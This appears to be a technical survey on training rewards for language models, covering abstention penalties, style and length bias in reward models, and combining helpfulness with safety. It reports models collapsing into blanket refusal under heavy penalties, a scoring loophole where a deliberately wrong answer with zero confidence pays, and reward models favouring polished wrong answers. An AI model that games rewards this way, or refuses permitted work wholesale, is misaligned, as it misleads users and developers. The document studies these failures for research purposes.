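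They intend this penalty for tests rather than as a training reward, and want the instructions for each question to state the threshold. They would call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answered exactly when its chance of being right exceeded whatever threshold it was given. The right penalty depends on the consequences of an error, which are greater for a drug interaction than for film trivia. So a person still has to decide how bad a mistake is compared with no answer, even when a checker decides whether the answer is correct.

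*TruthRL* (2025) uses similar scores for training, giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, and trains with GRPO. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, six times wrongly and twice with "I don't know". A two-way reward that treats both as failures gives all eight answers the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.75, so before scaling, abstentions have an advantage of 0.75 and errors one of −0.25. In the experiments, the two-way reward quickly reduced abstention to almost zero, while the three-way reward preserved it.

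As *TIAR* (2026) points out, these scores fix the threshold at 50%, which is too low for medical advice. *TIAR* instead varies the reward for abstaining, from 1 on questions the model always gets wrong to −1 on questions it always gets right. This strengthens the incentive at both ends but leaves the threshold at 50%, where abstaining and answering still have equal value.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) makes the reward for abstaining adjustable, which does move the threshold. An abstention reward of 0.5, with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, gives a threshold of 75%. These scores are the earlier example's 1, 0 and −3 on a different scale, and GRPO would treat both sets identically if it divided by the standard deviation.

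Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to express doubt. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes R-Tuning, in which researchers first test which questions a model gets right. They then train it on the correct answer to each question, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. The labels reflect the model's knowledge before training, so they may need updating as it learns.

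### When abstaining pays too well

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but is useless. Hosking and colleagues found that an instruction to write cautiously raised the rate of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, without any training. Reinforcement learning can make a model refuse far more often.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested several penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved school maths problems. Before training, 70.1% of the model's attempted answers were correct. If a model had that chance of being correct on every problem, answering and abstaining would be equally good at a penalty of 2.34.

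| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Result after 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | Abstains on 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | Abstains on 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | Answers 94% |
| 9.38 | 90% | Abstains on at least 99% (two runs) |

With the highest penalty, the model should have kept answering the problems it reliably solved, but it abstained even on those it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It seems to have learned whether answering is rewarded in general, not which problems it could solve. The model was small, and the prompt asked for "I don't know" if the model was not sure, which is vaguer than the stated threshold that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Still, the result shows that a penalty that sets the right threshold in theory doesn't guarantee selective abstention.

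*KARL* (2026) explains how such a collapse can happen under GRPO. Early in training, many groups of answers contain only errors and abstentions, and every such group makes abstaining more likely. If the model starts to abstain every time, all the answers in a group have the same score, so every advantage is zero. The model then gets no signal, even on questions it could answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this problem theoretically and presents it as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues.

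The same paper favours an approach close to one by Damani and colleagues, in which the model always answers but also states its confidence $q$. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, a reward of this kind is

$$c - w\,(q - c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. Its average is smallest when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right. With $w = 1$, a model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 points on average if it states 60% confidence, and 0.40 if it claims certainty.

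The weight $w$ must not be too large, because a model can always avoid the Brier penalty and score 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero. With $w = 3$, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success scores −0.25 on average, which is worse than the deliberate error. With $w$ below 1, an honest attempt with any chance of success scores above 0 on average.

If the stated confidence is accurate, the developer can choose the threshold after training instead of building it into the reward. A chatbot could then show an answer about a film at 60% confidence but withhold one about a drug interaction at the same confidence.

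## Style: a goal and a source of error

Style is everything a writer can change in an answer without changing its claims, such as length, format, tone and persona. Users care about style, so developers train for it. But it also sways judges who are meant to assess something else, and a reward model trained on their choices can score good presentation as if it were good content.

### The substitution test

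The definition doubles as a test. Someone rewrites an answer in another manner without adding, dropping or altering a claim, and any preference between the two versions is then a preference about style. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, state the conditions formally. Let $s(y)$ be the meaning of answer $y$ and $A_k(y)$ the strength of attribute $k$, such as formality or humour. A rewrite $y'$ that sets attribute $a$ to level $l$ should satisfy

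$$s(y') \approx s(y), \qquad A_a(y') \approx l, \qquad A_k(y') \approx A_k(y) \ \text{ for all } k \neq a.$$

The last condition is hard to meet, because a joke usually makes a text less formal as well.

Adding a friendly opening sentence to a response clearly changes only its style. Simplifying a textbook paragraph on photosynthesis for a child is harder to classify, because it also changes the content. For example, "Plants use sunlight to make food from air and water" omits chlorophyll, carbon dioxide and oxygen. Choosing which claims to leave out is a matter of helpfulness, and only the wording of the remaining claims is a matter of style.

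The tone of a warning can also change its content. "Do not take these together" and "you might mention this to your pharmacist some time" both indicate a problem, but the second implies that it can wait, which is a different claim about the danger. It therefore helps to compare what a reader would believe after reading each version, as well as the wording.

Researchers' rewrites meant to change only style can also change content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives a padded version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise, which adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a fall in cortisol. The paper's example of turning a sentence into a numbered list keeps the claims almost unchanged. Format is generally easier to isolate than length, because longer answers tend to say more.

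### Length in early RLHF

In 2023, many researchers knew that RLHF made answers longer but treated the added length as a side effect. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of preference data: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack Exchange) and synthetic preferences about conversations (RLCD).

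They sorted answers into bins of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Any gain within a bin must come from something other than length, while the rest of the gain comes from moving into bins of longer answers. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|.$$

With the WebGPT target of $L = 156$ tokens, a 156-token answer scores 1 and a 78-token answer scores 0.5, regardless of content. The last two columns of the table show how often simulated judges preferred the trained model to the starting model.

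| Data | Tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins with the reward model | Wins with the length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The simulated judges may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight WebGPT answers, their picks averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty helped, since it discourages repetitive padding and may have pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

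The experiment used small models and reward models that are now old, but it still undermines the common inference that a higher win rate after PPO means the reward model had learned much about quality.

### Testing content against style

*RM-Bench*, the 2024 benchmark used for some of the HelpSteer3 reward models' accuracy figures, tests whether reward models prefer correct answers regardless of style. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown (the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold type). A reward model compares every correct version with every incorrect one. In the "hard" comparisons, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

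In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. The model with the highest average accuracy in 2024 got 89.0% of easy comparisons right, 74.7% of those with matching styles and 46.6% of the hard ones, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. On hard maths comparisons, it got 28.4% right. Another model scored 69.4% on hard comparisons and 57.5% on easy ones, so it seems to have had the opposite bias, towards plain answers.

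The three versions differ somewhat in content. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the concise version and 351 in the detailed one, so the concise version must omit a good deal. Someone judging helpfulness could reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one mistake to a single correct sentence, but the benchmark is meant to test correctness, which requires choosing the correct sentence.

Human votes raise the same problem for public rankings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, added style to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks chatbots. If $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of two chatbots and $z$ is a list of style differences between their answers, the chance that A wins is

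$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}.$$

Here $f_k$ is a feature such as the number of tokens or headings, and $\gamma$ contains one coefficient for each feature. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

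The regression coefficient was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for lists, headings and bold type. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. Correcting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Other platforms and features give similar results. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer that was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones in 64% of LMArena comparisons. Controlling for tone, emoji and format lowered the rank of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena described this version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference"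 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The public version was a different model, so its users might not get the kind of answers that had won the votes.

### Biases that exceed human taste

People also prefer long or tidy answers, so a reward model that prefers them isn't necessarily in error. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compared models with people on the same pairs of answers. They rewrote answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and for each feature they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs. They tested four reward models and three general language models acting as judges.

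Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with it in more than 50% of cases for vagueness and jargon, but in only about 15% for list formatting. The language model judges preferred flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. *Style Outweighs Substance* also reports that the preferences of language model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

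The reward models' training data contained weaker versions of some of these preferences. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn a shortcut from a small imbalance. On the rewritten pairs, the added features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

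Some of the features are very simple. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold type. Flattery is more complicated. Fein and colleagues found that a reward model's bias towards agreeing with the user is hard to remove with the kind of linear correction that worked for hedging.

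### Correcting for style

The simplest correction charges for length. If $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\alpha$ is the charge per token, the corrected score is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\, n(y).$$

Suppose a long answer scores 0.8 higher than a short one and has 300 more tokens. A penalty of 0.002 per token subtracts 0.6 from the difference, leaving 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted share of judges who prefer the long answer falls from 69% to 55%. The penalty is the same whether the extra tokens repeat the question or explain a dangerous side effect.

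*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* puts the charge into the DPO loss. If $d$ is the chosen answer's DPO score minus the rejected answer's, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(d + \alpha\,[n(y_c) - n(y_r)]\big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.002$, the first update from a pair is about 29% weaker than under ordinary DPO when the chosen answer is 300 tokens longer, because the length term already accounts for part of the choice. The update is about 29% stronger when the chosen answer is 300 tokens shorter, since the judge must have liked it despite its shorter length.

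Another approach gives the reward model two outputs, or heads. ODIN, a 2024 method, trains one head to follow response length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and the developer discards the length head before reinforcement learning. Separating the two scores is difficult. *RM-Bench* tested an NVIDIA reward model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. The model's correctness scores clearly distinguished right from wrong answers only on the safety questions. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

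Regression on named features, as on LMArena, estimates from data how much to adjust for each feature, instead of leaving that choice to the developer. It can also reveal that a feature is being rewarded when the developer never wanted it to be. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model with readable criteria gave positive weight to sycophancy, although the constitution that guided the preference labels discourages it. The remedy was to constrain the signs of the weights so that desirable behaviour can't lower the score and undesirable behaviour can't raise it.

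Developers can also change the training data. Singhal and colleagues balanced preference pairs by length, which reduced the correlation between score and length on WebGPT from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added pairs in which the rejected answer was rewritten to contain more of an unwanted feature. The reward model's disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, with almost no change in general accuracy.

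Newer methods are more selective. *SteerRM* (2026) uses pairs of answers with contrasting styles to find style features inside a reward model, then suppresses them when the model scores an answer. Without retraining, this raised accuracy on *RM-Bench*'s hard comparisons by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) measured how each training pair affects a reward model's performance and weighted the pairs accordingly. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points and overall accuracy stayed the same, but performance fell on some safety questions. They traced the fall to a small class of training pairs.

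### When one bias replaces another

A policy can respond to a corrected reward in unexpected ways during training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model using GRPO with a length penalty. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the highest penalty.

| Measure | No charge | Highest charge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
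| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened answers, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on trivia questions, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalising length discourages hedging, which reward models already score low. Shorter answers may also give the model less room to work out a question, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

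The usual tests would not have revealed the problem, because they score a fixed set of answers while the trained policy writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. In their proof, the reward model and test data stay the same, and only the starting policy varies. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a policy or select answers, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. They surveyed 30 published works on corrections and found that none reports enough to establish that a correction succeeded.

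They also re-examined a method that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across all prompts, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models then gave higher scores to shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias had been in either direction. Best-of-n and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt matters more for training.

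### Style that readers value

All these corrections can remove part of the quality that the developer wanted to measure. If readers find a numbered list easier to follow, for example, the list makes the answer better, and its effect shouldn't be subtracted. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results for list formatting support this objection. Their reward models already preferred lists about as often as people did, and the correction increased disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3%.

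LMSYS acknowledges that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, so its regression on votes may attribute the improvement to length. The cause is also uncertain for loading time, which is not itself a measure of quality. Users on Scale AI's platform preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a delay with more thought, but acknowledges that something unmeasured could explain the correlation.

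The objection is right about helpfulness, since clear presentation helps people use an answer. It is much weaker when raters are supposed to judge truth, because formatting doesn't affect whether a claim is true. Whether to correct a signal for style therefore depends on the signal's goal. For example, a developer should keep the raw votes to find out which chatbot people enjoy using, but remove as much of the effect of formatting as possible to find out which is better at maths.

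Human taste is also a better standard for style than for facts. If most readers like a list, they can hardly be mistaken about liking it. But even when the goal is helpfulness, a reward model is wrong if it rewards lists more than readers' preference justifies, or rewards them where readers want prose, such as in a letter of condolence.

### Training for a particular manner

Reward-based fine-tuning pushes a model towards higher scores, but for most stylistic features, like the verbosity rated in HelpSteer, neither a higher nor a lower score is always better. Demonstrations avoid this problem because the model learns to imitate examples that already have a suitable length and tone. Filtering also works well, since a developer can count words or headings without knowing whether an answer is true. Conditioning on a label lets one model learn several styles, so the style can be chosen when the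 model is used.

SteerLM, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2023, is an example of conditioning. The researchers first train a model on human labels to predict ratings of attributes such as quality and humour. This model then rates a larger set of conversations, and the researchers fine-tune a language model to produce each answer from its prompt and ratings. The fine-tuned model can also write new answers for another round of rating and training. A user who wants a brief reply can request high helpfulness and low verbosity. For this to work, the training data needs examples with that combination. The HelpSteer data should contain them because its helpfulness and verbosity ratings are only weakly correlated.

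LIMA, a 2023 project led by researchers at Meta, is the best-known case for training on demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any preference training. People often found its answers as good as those of chatbots with far more training. The researchers proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format and manner to use with people.

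The result is good evidence that a model can learn a suitable style from few examples. It is weaker evidence that later training teaches little besides style, because human approval is influenced by style. A model could sound like a better chatbot and win many comparisons while remaining worse at difficult maths or code.

### Characters and personal tastes

Some developers want a model to show stable character traits, such as curiosity or directness, in all its conversations. In a 2024 account of Claude's character, Anthropic describes a variant of Constitutional AI in which Claude writes user messages relevant to a trait, produces several replies in line with the trait, and ranks them by how well they fit its character. Anthropic then trains a preference model on the rankings.

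*Open Character Training* (2025) applied a related method to three open models and 11 personas, including a humorous and a malevolent one. The researchers first trained each model with DPO, using replies written in character as the preferred responses and the model's ordinary replies as the rejected ones. They then fine-tuned it on its own reflections about its character and on conversations with itself. They report that these personas were harder to break than personas created by a system prompt, and that the training had little effect on general abilities.

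Character training is a partial exception to the rule that style favours demonstrations, since both methods use preference comparisons. But the judge compares replies with a written description, so the signal reflects a specific target as well as general liking. A model's character also affects its claims as well as its style. For example, a direct model may tell a user that a business plan will fail where a gentler one says nothing.

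People differ in the manner they like, and a single reward model averages their tastes. A simple alternative gives each user $u$ a personal set of weights $w_u$ on stylistic features $\phi(y)$:

$$r_u(x,y) = r(x,y) + w_u \cdot \phi(y).$$

The shared score $r$ covers what everyone wants, and a few comparisons from each user can be enough to estimate a few personal weights. Movva and colleagues improved their predictions by fitting weights for individual annotators. But the features need to be chosen carefully, because a personal weight on agreement with the user would reward sycophancy.

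Li and colleagues model the preferences of communities instead of individuals. A large language model rewrites Reddit comments to vary one attribute at a time, and small models learn from these rewrites to recognise 19 attributes. Another model learns how to weight each attribute in a given context. Across 45 communities, its average accuracy in predicting which comment received more votes was 46.6% higher than GPT-4o's. Scholarly communities valued longer comments, support groups valued empathy, and communities built around conflict valued sarcasm. Ten of the attributes are cultural values, such as tradition and security, so the models do not capture style alone.

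### Loss of variety

Optimising for average taste can make a model's answers more alike. Suppose a model writes half its answers as lists and half as prose, both equally accurate, and 60% of judges prefer lists. The Bradley-Terry score for lists is then 0.41 higher. With $\beta = 1$, the exact solution of the penalised problem produces lists 60% of the time, matching the judges. With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces them 98% of the time, and best-of-4 does so 94% of the time, so prose almost disappears even though 40% of judges prefer it.

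Repeated training can have the same effect even with a strong penalty. If the developer starts each round from the latest model and uses it as the new reference, four rounds with $\beta = 1$ raise the share of lists to 84%, although the increase in each round looks moderate.

Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained with RLHF gave considerably less varied answers than models trained only on demonstrations, although they performed better on unfamiliar prompts. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated preference training, using GPT-4o to infer which features explained preferences in the original data and in the trained models' answers. With two existing methods, the mix of features moved further from the original after each round.

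The remedy records the original mix of features and preserves it. A classifier predicts which features suit a new prompt, and an adjustment makes the predictions as a whole match the original proportions. Another model turns the chosen features into a system prompt, such as an instruction to be concise and formal, and the policy follows that prompt when writing its answers. This kept the features closer to the original mix and reduced the growth in answer length. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test that corrects for length, improved by 2.11% more than with repeated DPO.

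A varied mix of answers across prompts doesn't guarantee variety among answers to one prompt, which someone asking for ten story ideas needs. Kim and colleagues found that two answers written under the same system prompt were often too similar to compare usefully, so they used a different system prompt for each answer in a pair. A stronger KL penalty preserves more of the starting model's variety but also limits improvement. Personal weights are another solution to the example above, because the 60% who like lists can get them while the other 40% get prose.

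## Training for several goals at once

A chatbot's answer should be useful, safe, accurate and readable, so developers have to combine the signals for these goals. They can pool the data, add up the scores, raise one score while keeping another within a limit, or train separate models and merge them. Where the goals conflict, these methods can produce very different models from the same signals.

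### The Pareto front

Suppose a user asks how two cleaning products react to form a poisonous gas, and the model can write three answers. One reward model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, and a second does the same for safety.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with quantities | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| General explanation | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.9 |

One answer dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. An answer that no other dominates is Pareto optimal, and all such answers together form the Pareto front. None of the three answers here dominates another, so all three are on the front. The definition doesn't indicate which of them a developer should want. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to whole models, comparing their training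 losses on each goal.

A model that gives the detailed answer half the time and refuses the other half averages 0.5 on both goals. This is higher than the general explanation's 0.45 on each, even though half of the model's answers are dangerous and the other half are nearly useless. A method that compares only averages will therefore rank this erratic model above one that always gives the general explanation.

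### One mixed dataset

The simplest method is to pool helpfulness pairs and safety pairs and train on both. With DPO, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, write the resulting loss as

$$L = \gamma\, L_{\text{DPO}}(D_H) + (1-\gamma)\, L_{\text{DPO}}(D_S),$$

where $D_H$ and $D_S$ are the two sets of pairs and $\gamma$ is the share or weight of the helpfulness data. Each pair still concerns only one goal. A stock refusal can win a safety pair however useless it is, and nothing in that pair teaches the model to be useful as well.

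*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of mixing going wrong. A model trained on a plain mixture refused to write a harmless piece of code but produced harmful content when asked. This is only one example, and mixing doesn't always work so badly. The table shows Huang and colleagues' results for a Llama 3 model. The helpfulness column gives the share of comparisons won, with the starting model at 50%.

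| Training | Harmless answers | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO for safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| One goal after the other | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| Both goals at once | 99.5% | 54.4% |

Training for helpfulness and safety at once improved both compared with the starting model, and it also beat safety training alone on both. It scored about 14 points lower on helpfulness than training for helpfulness only. The pairs used for the last two rows already combined the goals to some extent, because the researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and chose the highest-scoring safe answer as the preferred one. A mixture of ordinary pairs might do worse.

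Zhang and colleagues relabel each pair by both goals. They start from the more helpful answer in the pair and calculate

$$g = \tfrac{3}{2} S_{\text{more helpful}} - \tfrac{1}{2} S_{\text{less helpful}},$$

where $S$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The label is 1.5 if only the more helpful answer is safe, 1 if both are, 0 if neither is, and −0.5 if only the less helpful one is. Training then pushes the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities towards this value, divided by the strength of the KL penalty. If the detailed answer above counts as unsafe and the general explanation as safe, the label is −0.5, so the model learns to prefer the general explanation although it is less helpful. Zhang and colleagues report that the method made open models 15% more harmless using public data, without loss of helpfulness.

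### Weighted sums

The usual way to combine the scores of several reward models is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Meta's researchers combined helpfulness, safety and hearts in a weighted sum. This method is easy to use, but it can't reach every point on the Pareto front. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1 - w$ on safety, the detailed answer scores $0.1 + 0.8w$, the refusal scores $0.9 - 0.8w$, and the general explanation always scores 0.45. The first two scores add up to 1, so one of them is always at least 0.5, and the general explanation can't win with any choice of weights.

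A KL penalty weakens this result but doesn't reverse it. If the three answers start out equally likely, the weights are equal and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exact solution of the penalised problem gives the general explanation a probability of 23% and the other two 38% each. With $\beta = 0.01$, the general explanation's probability falls to 0.3%.

Weights are also hard to choose in advance. Kim, Moondra and colleagues point out in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not get the behaviour they intended from weights of 0.75 and 0.25. In the cleaning-product example without a KL penalty, the model always gives the detailed answer if the weight on helpfulness is above 0.5 and always refuses if it is below 0.5.

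Kim and colleagues therefore look for a small set of models that contains a nearly optimal one for every weighting. Their algorithm trains a new model only when the existing ones don't cover some weighting well enough, then removes redundant models. A developer can read sample answers from each model before choosing one. In the example, two models would cover every weighting, but neither would ever give the general explanation, so the method shares this limitation with weighted sums.

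The best weights may also vary from prompt to prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a small network to predict weights from the prompt. For its training data, they take answers that people preferred, score them with every reward model, and turn the scores into weights:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. When $\tau$ is 1, a preferred answer that scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets weights of 73% and 27%. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as a guide but lets the weights keep adapting to the model's answers during training.

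The formula compares scores from different reward models, but the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every helpfulness score would leave the helpfulness rankings unchanged but raise the weight on helpfulness from 73% to 88%. The formula also treats a high score as a sign of importance. A polite answer to a simple question could score high for safety only because the question wasn't dangerous.

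Goals can also conflict within individual training steps. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. In a model with only two parameters, the gradient might be $(10, 0)$ for the helpfulness loss and $(-1, 1)$ for the safety loss. A small step against their average, $(4.5, 0.5)$, lowers the helpfulness loss but raises the safety loss. A small step in the direction $(-1, -2)$ would lower both.

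Chen and colleagues look for such steps. Their method searches near the weighted gradient for a direction that improves the goal that would gain least, and limits each goal's share of the correction to the weight the developer gave it. In tests on summarisation and safety with models from three families, they report better trade-offs than existing methods that also use no reward model. But they also prove that their method converges to points where the weighted loss has zero gradient, so it is mainly a better way to reach the kind of solution a weighted loss defines.

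### Switches and products

Meta's Llama 2 chat model used a switch between two reward models. The reward was

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if } r_{\text{safety}}(x,y) < 0.15 \text{ or the prompt was flagged,} \\ r_{\text{helpfulness}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On an ordinary prompt, the reward therefore depended on helpfulness unless the answer looked clearly unsafe. On a prompt flagged as a safety risk, it depended only on safety. For safe-completions, OpenAI multiplies the two scores, which isn't a weighted sum either. The table applies each rule to the three answers.

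| Answer | Equal weights | Switch, ordinary prompt | Switch, flagged prompt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| General explanation | 0.45 | **0.45** | 0.45 | **0.20** |
| Refusal | 0.50 | 0.10 | **0.90** | 0.09 |

Both the switch on an ordinary prompt and the product choose the general explanation. The product does so because a very low score on either goal makes the whole reward low. Zhang and colleagues show that their relabelling corresponds to a related product, which adds a constant to each score so that the other score still counts when one is zero. With the average safety score and 0.5 as the constants, this product also ranks the general explanation first of the three answers, at 0.89, against 0.83 for the refusal and 0.82 for the detailed answer.

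The reward can jump sharply at the safety threshold where the switch happens. A very helpful answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while the same answer with a safety score of 0.16 might get 0.9. Small errors in the safety model therefore matter a great deal near the threshold, and training strongly favors answers that just clear it. Above the threshold, extra safety adds no reward on ordinary prompts. On flagged prompts, extra helpfulness adds no reward, so a refusal scores higher than a careful explanation. The result then depends heavily on how many harmless prompts the developer flags by mistake.

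### Constraints

A weighted sum trades safety for helpfulness at a fixed rate, but a developer may prefer to set a minimum level of safety and make the model as helpful as possible while meeting it. A minimum safety score of 0.4 excludes the detailed answer. The general explanation is then the best choice because it is more helpful than the refusal.

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, is the best-known method based on a constraint. Labellers judge helpfulness and harm separately. The helpfulness labels train a reward model $r$ and the harm labels train a cost model $c$, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. The policy then maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit $d$. To do so, the developer solves

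$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - d\big).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets the weight on safety. Training raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. The limit therefore determines the weight, and nobody has to choose it in advance.

However, the limit applies to the *average* cost. Let the cost of each answer be 1 minus its safety score, and set the limit at 0.6, which is the same as requiring an average safety of 0.4. A model that gives the detailed answer with probability $p$ and otherwise refuses has an average safety of

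$$0.1p + 0.9(1-p) = 0.9 - 0.8p,$$

which is at least 0.4 as long as $p$ is no more than 0.625. The best policy under this constraint therefore gives the dangerous answer 62.5% of the time and refuses the other 37.5%. Its average helpfulness is 0.60, compared with 0.45 for always giving the general explanation.

This happens because the formula is a weighted sum for any fixed $\lambda$. The detailed answer scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 1, and the refusal scores highest when it is above 1. At 1 they tie, and the general explanation still comes last. During training, $\lambda$ could swing around 1, with the policy switching between the detailed answer and the refusal. A KL penalty would smooth the swings, but it wouldn't put the general explanation first.

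In practice the average also covers different prompts, so a model can satisfy a constraint on expected cost and still give a few people extremely dangerous answers, as long as very safe answers to harmless questions offset them. For example, if the limit is an average cost of zero and 99 harmless answers each have a cost of −0.1, the hundredth answer can have a cost of 9.9.

A developer can reduce this problem by changing what the cost measures. Suppose the cost is 1 for an answer with a safety score below 0.4 and 0 for any other answer, and the average cost cannot exceed 0.01. The policy can then give the detailed answer at most 1% of the time, and does best by giving the general explanation the other 99%. This limits how often the model breaks the rule, but not how badly. Separate limits for different kinds of request would prevent safe answers to harmless questions from offsetting unsafe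 answers to dangerous ones.

Zhang and colleagues describe Safe RLHF and Llama 2's approach as successfully resolving the tension between safety and helpfulness, but they object to the amount of work involved. A safety reward model needs enough unsafe answers from the particular model being trained, and collecting those usually takes a lot of red-teaming.

### Normalising each reward separately

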